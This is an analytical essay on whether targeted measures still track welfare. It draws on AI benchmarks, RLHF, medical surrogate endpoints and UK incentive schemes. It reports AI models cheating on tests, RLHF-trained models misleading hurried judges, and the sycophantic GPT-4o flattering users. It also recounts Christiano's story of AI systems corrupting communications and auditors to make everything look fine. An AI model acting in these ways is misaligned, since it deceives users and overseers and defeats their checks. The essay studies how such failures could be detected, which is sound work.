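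The best models were also nearing the maximum score on some benchmarks, with over 95 per cent on GSM8k by mid-2024. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning that they no longer separated the leading models well. Saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5 per cent) than among those under two years old (42.9 per cent). The models may still have the ability that a saturated benchmark was meant to measure, as with Strathern's exam that everyone passes.

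### Publishing only the best score

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, became the best-known ranking of chatbots. Users ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Users keep asking new questions, so nobody can memorize the test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million of these contests involving 243 models. It found that the organizers had let a few companies enter several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

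Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. The top version's rating will on average be about 20 points too high. On the usual 400-point scale for such ratings, a 20-point lead predicts winning 53 per cent of contests instead of 50, which can matter when the leaders are close. If the versions really differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is deserved, and a company has good reason to release its best version. New votes on the chosen version would remove the part of its lead that came from luck. But Singh and colleagues note that the version on the leaderboard wasn't guaranteed to be the one the public could use.

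Large companies also got more Arena data to train on. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights shared about 30 per cent. When Singh and colleagues raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Some of that gain may be real improvement rather than inflation, because training on questions that people really ask may make a model better at answering people. The test resembles the Arena too closely to show how much of the gain carries over to other uses.

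The organizers also quietly retired 205 of the 243 models but listed only 47 as retired. When many models drop out, the remaining ones have fewer opponents in common, which makes the ratings less reliable.

The gap was discovered because a competitor complained. Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought the organizers were showing one of them to users too rarely. Cohere contacted the organizers in November 2024, and the study appeared the following April, about two years after the leaderboard began. Cohere had an obvious interest in the result, which the authors disclosed, but it also had a reason to investigate that most users of the leaderboard lacked.

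### Code that passes its tests

Programming benchmarks seem safer because a computer can run the code. SWE-bench collects real problems from open-source projects and counts a fix as correct if it passes automated tests. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that human programmers had checked for fairness.

Eighteen months later OpenAI reported that the selection was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its staff had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Bad tests lower a good model's score, but leaked answers raise a weak model's score and may help it pass a bad test. It's therefore hard to say what has improved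 when scores on such a benchmark rise from 75 to 80 per cent. We can't estimate from the audit how many of the other 362 problems were faulty, because the auditors chose problems that models often failed.

A close reading of the failures exposed the problem, and nobody had much reason to do one while scores were low and rising steadily. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later in 2026 audited it too.

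Even a sound test covers only part of what programmers want. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, asked people who maintain some of these software projects to review fixes written by AI. It reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, after adjusting for how often they reject human work. Some of the rejected code broke other parts of the program, and some was badly written.

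This shows that a passing score overstated how much of the work was finished. It doesn't show that the AI systems couldn't have produced acceptable code, because they had no chance to respond to comments and try again, as a human contributor normally would. It also doesn't show a Goodhart failure, which would require that acceptable fixes had stopped becoming more common as scores rose. The comparison came more than two years after SWE-bench was released, although any maintainer could have made it in the first week.

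Some models have found ways to pass tests without doing the task. Ulurmak and Kurban mention an earlier METR report on leading models that exploited the testing software or tests they could see, and they caution that such examples don't show how common the behaviour is. METR ran into the same problem in June 2026 when it estimated the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

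The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, and METR considered neither robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating, but counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR found the gap during the evaluation because it was looking for cheating, and it published both results. If a developer had reported only one pass rate, readers would have had no sign of the problem.

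### When approval is both the target and the check

Many of the things people want from a chatbot, such as good advice, have no answer key, so developers train it against a reward model built from people's choices between pairs of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics involved, give the standard assumption:

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

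The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards, so the predicted preference wouldn't change if both answers became worse by the same amount. Comparisons of this kind can therefore teach a chatbot which answer people like more, but not whether either answer is good enough. Developers often also use people's approval to judge the finished chatbot, so the training target and the evaluation can share the same errors.

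*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment on two tasks with known right answers, answering questions about long passages and writing short programs. Human judges had between 3 and 10 minutes for each answer. After the model was trained on human feedback, the judges approved more of its answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. The researchers could detect this because they knew the right answers. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) also knew the right answers in *Better Call Reward*, and found that a legal model's accuracy fell from 50 to 7 per cent while its proxy score rose.

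In another run, the researchers rewarded the model only for being correct. Correctness went up, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, so judges were often unsure about answers that were right. Approval had earlier risen without a real improvement, and here it largely failed to reflect one. The judges in both runs were in a hurry, and judges with more time or expertise might have done better, but most people who use a chatbot are also in a hurry.

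### Three days in April

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to at the time. The new version was strikingly *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. People posted examples of it praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

On 2 May, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, its account of what had gone wrong. Among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

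Before OpenAI released the new version, it did well on the standard automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But expert testers who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' vague impression against favourable numbers. It went with the numbers, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

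The user trial added little to the evaluations here because it had the same weakness as the thumbs-up reward. People who enjoy flattery will press the button and will also prefer the flattering version in a trial. The testers' impression was imprecise, but it was a better check because it didn't depend on whether they felt flattered. The interview in the earlier example was likewise noisier than a second test but more useful.

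Three days is very quick compared with eight years for ImageNet's labels. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, the change was sudden, and they could compare the new version with the previous week's. The flattery was also crude enough to look ridiculous in a screenshot.

### Conversations that users liked

A less obvious problem might never produce such complaints. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for one such problem, *disempowerment potential*, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. Disempowerment potential is roughly the risk that a conversation leaves someone less able to see their situation clearly or to judge and act for themselves. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that he was being persecuted or was enormously important. In others, it firmly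 judged the morals of someone it knew only from the user's account, or wrote entire personal messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

Fewer than one in a thousand conversations in the study were severe cases, or at most about 1,500. At that rate, a chatbot service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100,000 severe cases daily. Severe cases were considerably more common when people talked about relationships and other personal matters.

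Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues say only that this may reflect a tension between what users like in the short term and what keeps them in control of their lives. Their caution seems right, because they measured the potential for harm, and a person who sends a message written by Claude may still be happy with the result a year later. People who discuss their relationships with a chatbot may also rate more generously than those who ask it to fix a spreadsheet. Even so, the ratings can't serve as evidence that these conversations are harmless, since they rose with the potential for harm.

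The study also found that conversations with disempowerment potential had become more common over time, possibly because the model changed or because people started to bring it more personal problems. Sharma and colleagues describe their study as the first large-scale one of its kind, so nobody outside the company could have followed the rise as it happened. The company itself would not have seen it in the approval ratings. If the link between approval and disempowerment is causal, a developer that used those ratings to choose between two versions of a chatbot would tend to pick the one with more of these conversations.

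## Which methods can show that a targeted measure still tracks welfare?

A chatbot developer that relies on approval ratings is in much the same position as a regulator deciding whether to approve a heart drug. The regulator wants to know whether patients will live longer, but finding out can take years, so it often accepts an earlier measurement such as blood pressure. Medical researchers call this measurement a *surrogate endpoint* and the outcome it stands in for the *true endpoint*. A surrogate is a proxy, and it becomes a target once regulators accept it, because drug companies then look for compounds that improve it. Medicine has the most developed methods for checking such proxies, partly because one of them failed badly.

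### The drugs that steadied the heart

Many heart attack survivors have frequent extra heartbeats, and those with more of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors were widely prescribing drugs that suppressed the extra beats, believing this would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing that belief in June 1987. It enrolled heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. The investigators first tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient and used a portable recorder to check whether one of them suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, they had found a drug that did so for 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these patients were then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo, so the investigators already knew that the drugs improved the surrogate in the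 people they were studying.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7 per cent) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 per cent). That is roughly one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but there were 33 of these events among patients taking the drugs and 9 among those taking the placebo.

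The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died (Journal Watch). Few deaths in either group were unrelated to the heart (3 on the drugs and 5 on placebo). The investigators kept testing moricizine, which had shown no clear excess of deaths, but stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because too many patients were dying (Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

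Earlier studies had linked extra beats to a higher risk of death, even when comparing patients whose hearts pumped equally well. But a drug can stop the extra beats without removing the danger they signal, and these drugs can also cause dangerous rhythms. The final analysis did not establish exactly what caused the extra deaths.

Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the news broke. Multiplying that figure by the trial's excess death rate would give thousands of deaths, but many of these people had other rhythm problems, which the trial did not study. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later overgeneralized the drugs' failure in a similar way, by applying the result to kinds of heart disease for which they had no direct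 evidence.

Drug companies may have put pressure on the choice of the surrogate as well as on the surrogate itself. In *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Leefmann (2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of a conference that the companies and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, organized to decide what evidence these drugs needed. In this account, most speakers favoured the industry's position, and the meeting endorsed suppression of extra beats as an endpoint even though the experts openly disagreed. Leefmann assumes that Holman's account is correct and doesn't test it.

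### What a valid surrogate has to do

In the same year as the CAST report, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a surrogate. *Informed decision‐making* quotes him as saying that a surrogate should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". His definition requires that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint.

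To check whether a surrogate fits this definition, researchers use four criteria, which Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out as follows:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true endpoint.
3. The surrogate is related to the true endpoint.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate result, the true endpoint doesn't depend on which treatment they received.

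The fourth criterion, which matters most, requires that the surrogate capture the treatment's entire effect on the true endpoint. Suppression of extra heartbeats can't have met this criterion, because a drug that affected survival only by reducing a sign of danger would have lowered deaths.

Prentice's criteria are hard to apply. The second requires evidence that the treatment affects the true endpoint, and anyone with that evidence no longer needs a surrogate for that treatment. The fourth requires showing that the treatment has no remaining effect on the true endpoint after adjusting for the surrogate, but a small study can easily miss such an effect. Even when all the criteria hold, they guarantee that the surrogate meets Prentice's definition only if both endpoints are yes-or-no outcomes. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a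 guideline for planning trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

One attempted repair was to calculate how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate ÷ total effect)

In two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, the total effect on survival was 0.149 on a logarithmic scale, and −0.051 after adjustment for the time until the cancer progressed. The proportion of the effect explained by time to progression is therefore 1 + 0.051/0.149, or 134 per cent. A proportion can't exceed 100 per cent, so Buyse and colleagues proposed a different measure.

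### Comparing effects across trials

People easily confuse two questions about a surrogate endpoint. One is whether *patients* who do well on the surrogate also do well on the true endpoint. The other is whether the treatment improves the true endpoint more in *trials* where it improves the surrogate more. A regulator considering a new drug needs to answer the second, because it will know only the drug's effect on the surrogate. School targets raise the same problem, since a policy can raise scores without raising pupils' later earnings.

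For each trial, Buyse and colleagues estimated the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true endpoint. They then used a trial-level R² to measure how well the first effect predicts the second across trials, from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction). An individual-level R² measures how well the surrogate predicts the true endpoint in individual patients.

Their ovarian cancer data came from four trials with 1,194 patients. Four points are too few to fit a line, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave them 50 points. The trial-level R² was 0.94, and they concluded that time to progression was a good surrogate for survival. Using it would save only a modest amount of time, though, because most patients died within a year of progression.

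Their second example was an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. The surrogate was the change in a patient's eyesight after six months, and the true endpoint was the change after a year. Across 36 centres, the trial-level R² was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48. They judged both too low, even though the surrogate and the true endpoint were the same measurement taken six months apart.

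Buyse and colleagues also used the two larger cancer trials to predict the results of the two smaller ones. From the effects on progression, they predicted that typical survival would be about 19 per cent longer in one trial and 11 per cent longer in the other. The actual differences were about 15 and 3 per cent. These are fair predictions of trials not used in the fitting, but the margins of error were so wide that the results would also have been consistent with a prediction of no effect.

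Splitting trials into hospitals also creates a shared error. Some units had as few as two patients. If chance puts a hospital's healthier patients on the new treatment, both progression and survival will look better there, even if the treatment does nothing. Since the individual-level R² was 0.89, this kind of luck alone could produce a trial-level R² of about 0.89. A different model, which separates luck among patients from real differences between hospitals, gave 0.95, but its standard error was 0.10 instead of 0.02. The surrogate may well be as good as it looks, but these data are weaker evidence of that than the figure of 0.94 suggests.

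### When every link looks right

A drug may not help patients even if it improves a surrogate and improving that surrogate helps patients. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, called this the *surrogate paradox* and showed that it can occur even for surrogates that meet several of the standard criteria.

Side effects are the obvious cause of the paradox, but it can occur even when a drug acts only through the surrogate. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug. In 700 of them, it makes an irregular heartbeat regular but leaves their risk of dying at 10 per cent. In the other 300, it makes a regular heartbeat irregular, which raises their risk of dying from 5 to 20 per cent.

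| Patients | Heartbeat without the drug | Heartbeat with the drug | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Irregular | Regular | 70 | 70 |
| 300 | Regular | Irregular | 15 | 60 |
| All 1,000 | 300 regular | 700 regular | 85 | 130 |

The drug more than doubles the number of patients with a regular heartbeat, which is the surrogate. A regular heartbeat lowers the risk of death on average, and patients who have one die less often both with the drug and without it. Yet the drug causes 45 extra deaths, because it makes the heartbeat regular in patients who gain nothing from the change and irregular in patients who need a regular one. A test-score target could do similar harm if it led schools to raise the scores of pupils for whom extra learning mattered little and neglect those for whom it mattered most.

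Statisticians have since identified conditions under which this can't happen. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues. First, higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes in both the treated and untreated groups. Second, treated patients must be at least as likely as untreated patients to exceed any given surrogate value. Third, among patients with the same surrogate value, the treated must do at least as well as the untreated. The example breaks only the third. Among patients with regular heartbeats, 10 per cent of those on the drug die, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

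But researchers can't check the third condition for a new drug without waiting to see which patients die, and they use surrogates to avoid that wait. They can check it on older drugs and assume that the new one is similar. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists later work, including a study of how far such assumptions can fail before the paradox becomes possible and another that bounds the share of individuals who are harmed even though their surrogate improves.

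### From one drug to the next

Buyse and colleagues acknowledged that applying a surrogate to a new kind of treatment involves a "leap of faith", which rests mainly on biology. For example, Maloney notes that beta blockers, a different class of heart drug, had improved survival among patients with these arrhythmias, apparently for reasons unrelated to the extra beats. Someone who judged both classes by how well they suppressed extra beats could have preferred the drugs that killed people to beta blockers.

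A measure may track welfare when an institution raises it in one way but not in another. For example, smaller classes and weekly practice papers may both raise test scores by 5 points. If a study finds that score gains from smaller classes lead to higher earnings, that doesn't show that gains from practice papers will too. Researchers can therefore validate a measure only for particular methods of raising it, and setting a target tends to change which methods people use.

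Regulators still rely heavily on surrogates. The FDA's accelerated approval programme lets companies sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate if they then run trials to confirm that patients benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the agency had approved in this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 (43 per cent). Wallach and colleagues (2024) looked at 37 surrogates that the FDA accepts for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, they found no pooled analysis of trials that related effects on the surrogate to effects on patients' health.

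The cancer figure includes every approval in a period, so it is close to the cohort that would be useful for targets in general. It shows that surrogate-based approvals often go for years without evidence that patients benefit, but it isn't a failure rate. Some of the other 26 uses had unfinished trials, and some trials may have been too small or may have measured only another surrogate.

### Deciding beforehand what failure would look like

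Governments rarely test targets as carefully as companies test drugs, but they could borrow several features of drug trials. The cheapest is to register each target on the day it begins. Officials would record the goal, a separate measure of progress toward it, the date they will check that measure and the result that would count as failure. If the register covered every target the government adopted, nobody could later present five successes without revealing how many other targets there had been.

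Critics would also have to register their predictions. For example, someone who expects a hospital target to harm patients would have to say in advance which patients and how soon. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people might exploit a measure before they adopt it. A register could include those predictions so that auditors know which exploits to check for.

CAST also shows why it helps to have people with no stake in a trial judge its results. The safety board that reviewed the interim deaths was independent of the investigators and the manufacturers. Maloney reports that the results surprised the board, yet within days the investigators were told to stop giving the two drugs.

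A register can't fix a poor check measure, and a vague or lenient failure criterion may let a bad target pass. The study used as the check must also be large enough to detect failure. If CAST had compared two groups of 100 patients, its death rates would have meant about 8 deaths on the drugs and 3 on placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five, so the investigators would probably have reported no significant harm. A good register would also state the size of the study and allow a verdict of "inconclusive".

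### Checks that people can't prepare for

Another approach is to use measures that people can't predict. Suppose a health department publishes 50 indicators and picks five at random at the end of each year. A hospital that puts its effort into faking one indicator has only a one in ten chance that it will count. Manheim points out that setting the lottery's rules in advance reduces the risk that officials will pick measures that favour their friends. He argues from examples rather than field tests, and he also lists drawbacks. Hospitals have to wait for feedback, and they may think it unfair if their strongest results aren't picked.

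Complete secrecy usually doesn't last. People work out what an organization measures from whom it rewards, and managers whose own results depend on the figures have a reason to leak them. Even when an exam is new every year, people can learn which kinds of questions to expect, as they did in Texas. Secrecy works better for a check that carries no reward, since hardly anyone has a reason to find out what it is, but the check becomes a target too once it affects pay.

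Hidden and rotating measures can expose gains that are specific to one indicator, but not neglect of something that none of the 50 covers, or a trick that improves all 50 at once, such as turning away the sickest patients. Adding more varied measures helps, and Manheim argues that even a crude measure of a neglected subject can be worth having. But he warns that a large, complicated set makes it harder for its designers to see how people are gaming it.

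Random audits can reveal false or missing records. Auditors draw cases at random, instead of inspecting the hospitals that look suspicious, and check each case closely, perhaps by calling the patient. If they find 20 false entries among 400 records, the true share is probably between 3 and 7 per cent, however many records there are in total. The timing should also be random. English hospitals knew in which weeks the government would measure their waiting times, so they could bring in extra staff for those weeks.

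An audit of this kind mostly tests whether the record is true. If an emergency department admits a patient just to meet the four-hour limit, the auditors will confirm that the admission happened and pass the entry. To catch the problem, they would need to decide whether the patient had to be admitted, which takes more judgement and so leaves more room for error. Audits also discourage cheating, so a measure that is accurate during an audit may not stay accurate afterwards.

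### Turning the pressure up and down

An experiment could test whether a targeted measure still tracks welfare only because nobody has tried hard to raise it. An agency could randomly assign its offices bonuses of different sizes for raising the same measure, then compare the offices on a separate measure of welfare that carries no bonus. Manheim recommends something similar, giving different groups different measures or weights to learn what effect each has.

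Suppose three groups of offices get bonuses of £0, £500 and £5,000 per employee. The target rises by 2, 8 and 15 points, and the check by 2, 5 and 3. The largest bonus raises the target most but does less good than the middle one. This suggests that the benefit peaks at a bonus below £5,000, but the peak could be at £300 or £3,000, and finding it would require more groups with different bonuses.

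This method most directly addresses the doubt about weak pressure, but it can't show what would happen with bonuses larger than those tested. A short experiment may also miss tricks that take years to learn. And a bonus changes only how much people want to raise the number, while new software could make them much better at raising it even if the bonus stayed the same.

Researchers can address the concern that two measures share the same errors by following people to later outcomes, such as earnings or deaths. Coaching that also raises scores on a second test is unlikely to raise a pupil's earnings at 28 unless she learned something useful.

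The main drawback is the delay. A child who is ten when a target begins will not turn 28 for eighteen years, and by then the school may use another test and different teaching methods. Many other things also affect earnings, so researchers need many pupils and a comparison group that faced less pressure. CAST was quick because so many of its patients were at risk of dying within months. For slower outcomes, the best compromise may be to check an early measure against the late outcome for the first few groups of pupils, and to repeat the check whenever teachers change how they raise the scores.

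### Taking the incentive away

An agency can also stop paying for a measure and see what happens. From 2004, the United Kingdom paid general practitioners (family doctors) for meeting a long list of targets, judged by what they entered in patients' electronic records. In 2014, England dropped the payments for some of these targets. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin et al., 2018) compared 12 targets that lost their payments with 6 that kept them, using records from 2,819 practices with more than 20 million patients.

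All 12 measures that no longer earned practices money fell in the first year, while the 6 that still did hardly changed, so a general decline in English practices can't explain the drop. The largest fall was in recorded lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure, which dropped by 62 percentage points. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12 points, and the share of heart patients with controlled cholesterol fell by 11.

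Care may have got worse because doctors stopped doing things once nobody paid for them, or doctors may have recorded less of what they did. A doctor has to type in that she advised a patient to exercise, whereas laboratory results usually enter the record automatically. Indicators that rely on laboratory tests fell much less, which suggests that a large part of the 62-point fall was a change in recording. This isn't proof, since a busy doctor may also find it easier to skip a talk about exercise than a blood test.

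Recording may have worsened because doctors went on giving the advice without noting it, in which case the old figures were accurate and the new ones are too low. Or doctors may previously have ticked the box without giving much advice, in which case the old figures were inflated and patients lost little when the payments ended. The records look the same either way. Surveying patients before and after 2014 about whether their doctor had talked to them about exercise could have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

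The falls in laboratory indicators are harder to attribute to changes in data entry, so some care probably did change. But a missing blood test can count as uncontrolled cholesterol, so even the 11-point fall may partly reflect fewer tests rather than worse cholesterol. And because the study measured documented care, it doesn't show whether more patients had strokes or heart attacks. It does show that the payments strongly affected the indicators, so anyone who cites those indicators as successes can't also dismiss the incentive as too weak to matter.

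Each of these methods is strongest against one of the three doubts, so a convincing evaluation would usually need several of them.

| Design | Doubt it mainly answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registering every target and its failure criterion | Selection | A poor check measure, or a study too small to detect failure |
| Comparing effects across all trials or sites | Selection, if it leaves none out | New ways of raising the measure |
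| Hidden or rotating measures | Proxy ground truth | Tricks that raise every measure, and neglect of what none of them covers |
| Random audits | Proxy ground truth, where records may be false | True records of useless work |
| Varying the stakes | Weak pressure | Stronger pressure than the experiment applied, and tricks that take years to learn |
| Following people to late outcomes | Proxy ground truth | Changes in the measure or the methods since the study began |
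| Withdrawing the incentive | Weak pressure | Whether the care changed or only the records |

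## Could we tell real tracking from the unnoticed drift of slow-failure AI stories?

The methods in the previous section work best with outcomes that the people under pressure can't easily change, such as deaths or adult earnings. In slow-failure stories, AI systems eventually produce most of the records as well as the results, so even a careful auditor might find nothing wrong.

### What an observer would see

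Christiano described how this might look in a short story published in 2021, two years after his original post. AI systems run factories, invest people's savings and advise the army. Some early failures are embarrassing. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the drones can corrupt its communications and make everything look fine. People respond by penalizing the adviser when the fraud comes to light, replacing false figures with corrected ones and watching the city by satellite. They also audit the auditors and add hundreds of cameras, and the AI systems learn to make sure nothing will look suspicious next year either.

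After that, people are healthier and happier "in every way they can measure". They no longer understand what most factories make or how their treaties work, but they can see that nobody is dying. Eventually the machinery for detecting problems breaks down, and no report shows it. This fits his earlier comment about monitoring videos that would still look fine. He didn't offer the story as a forecast, and wrote that it had a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expected.

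The favorable measurements in the middle of the story are accurate. People do live well for a time, but they lose the ability to tell whether this will last and to change course. The proxies track people's present welfare almost to the end. But if the goal is lasting control over their future, the drift begins much earlier, and even a perfect measure of present welfare wouldn't show it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar outcome that doesn't require anyone to corrupt a sensor. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems did most of the work, people might still be rich from shares or state benefits but lose influence over what the economy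 produces. A government run largely by AI might reduce crime and petty corruption and improve public services while citizens' votes had less and less effect.

The paper includes a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Someone tracking wages during the rise would see roughly what an optimist expects.

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, made the more general point in his summary of Clarke's post that all clear, easily defined measures will probably be going up, because people can turn any of them into a target. One of Clarke's historical parallels is New Zealand, where trade with the British made Māori better off at first, before the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and conflict. A study of living standards in the early years could have found a real improvement and no sign of what came later.

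### Why good readings are weak evidence

Suppose a targeted measure has a 95 per cent chance of a good reading this year if it tracks welfare, and a 90 per cent chance if it is drifting unnoticed. Someone who thinks the two equally likely and then sees a good reading should lower their estimate of the chance of drift from 50 to 49 per cent. Ten good years would lower it to 37 per cent if each year were an independent test. But whatever hid the drift in the first year would probably hide it in the next nine, so the right figure could be much closer to 49.

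Optimists cite rising living standards as evidence against slow-failure stories, while pessimists see the same figures as a sinister sign. Since both sides expected the figures to rise, the increase shouldn't change either side's mind.

### What is a clean audit worth?

An audit provides more evidence if it is much more likely to pass a sound measure than a drifting one. Let its *power* be the share of drifting measures that it catches, and suppose it passes sound measures 95 per cent of the time. If d is the chance of drift before the audit, then after a clean result:

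chance of drift = d(1 − power) ÷ [d(1 − power) + 0.95(1 − d)]

With even odds and a power of 20 per cent, the chance of drift after a clean audit is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.475), or 46 per cent. With a power of 90 per cent, it is about 10 per cent. The table gives this chance for three starting points.

| Power of the audit | Started at 20% | Started at 50% | Started at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
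| 20% | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| 50% | 12% | 34% | 68% |
| 90% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |

An audit with a power of 5 per cent is useless, because it flags sound measures as often as drifting ones. At 20 per cent, two people who disagreed before the audit disagree almost as much afterwards. Only a very powerful audit would bring them close to agreement.

A weak audit is more informative when it finds drift than when it finds none. If drift is as likely as not beforehand and the audit has a power of 20 per cent, a positive result raises the chance of drift to 80 per cent. People can therefore take such an audit's positive results seriously while giving little weight to its clean ones.

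That stops being true if the auditors raise alarms regardless of the facts. Late in Christiano's story, people can consult AI auditors trained to be sceptical, who always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way anyone understands. Other AI auditors always report that all is well. The sceptical auditors have a power of 100 per cent, but they are worthless because they would also report a problem with every sound measure.

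The most direct way to measure an audit's power is to plant distortions and count how many the auditors find. Someone could insert false entries in a hospital's records, or train an AI system to cheat in a particular way, without telling the auditors. If they find 18 out of 20, the best estimate of the power is 90 per cent, but it could plausibly be as low as 68 per cent. Starting from even odds, a clean audit would leave a 10 per cent chance of drift if the power is 90 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance if it is 68. If they find 180 out of 200, the power is unlikely to be much below 85 per cent, and at 85 per cent a clean audit would leave about a 14 per cent chance of drift.

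Researchers can also test auditors on past failures, giving them only the information available before anyone discovered the problem. For instance, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's standard evaluations, so a pass on the same evaluations would have been little reassurance about the next version.

But people can plant only the kinds of distortion they have thought of. Suppose half of real drift resembles the planted cases, and the auditors catch 90 per cent of it. They catch only 10 per cent of the other half, which is of a kind nobody imagined. Overall, the audit catches 50 per cent of real drift. Starting from even odds, a clean result leaves a 34 per cent chance of drift, but auditors who judge by the planted cases believe the chance is 10 per cent.

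### Why a good audit may stop working

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wishes AI safety research were more like car safety research. A test crash gives a good idea of what would happen in a real one, and if the tests miss a fault, the usual result is a few accidents and a recall. He gives four reasons why tests of AI systems may be less reliable. Each is also a reason to doubt that an audit will remain as reliable as it has been.

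He calls one the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while his rivals were failing drug tests but turned out to be doping in sophisticated ways. Suppose auditors catch 60 of 100 distortions a month, developers retrain the AI system, and the auditors then catch 15. If they still catch 60 per cent of distortions, the total has fallen to 25. If the retraining taught the system to avoid detection and they now catch only 15 per cent, there are still 100. Auditors could distinguish the two explanations by planting new distortions and counting how many are caught, but only if these were as well hidden as those the retrained system would produce.

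The King Lear problem is that people behave differently once they hold power. Lear divided his kingdom according to how well his daughters professed to love him, and discovered their contempt only after he had given the kingdom away. Auditors test AI systems that people can still modify or shut down, and the results may not carry over to systems that people can no longer control.

Karnofsky's third reason, the lab mice problem, was that the AI systems of the time weren't capable enough to show the behaviour that worried him, so studying them was like studying human medicine using only mice. This problem has become less serious, and METR, for example, has caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests. Karnofsky also suggested deliberately training AI systems to deceive their supervisors for researchers to study, which is a way of planting distortions.

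Finally, he compares preparing for AI systems far more capable than people to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. Such systems might plan with concepts that humans couldn't learn, or coordinate so well that nobody could use one to supervise another.

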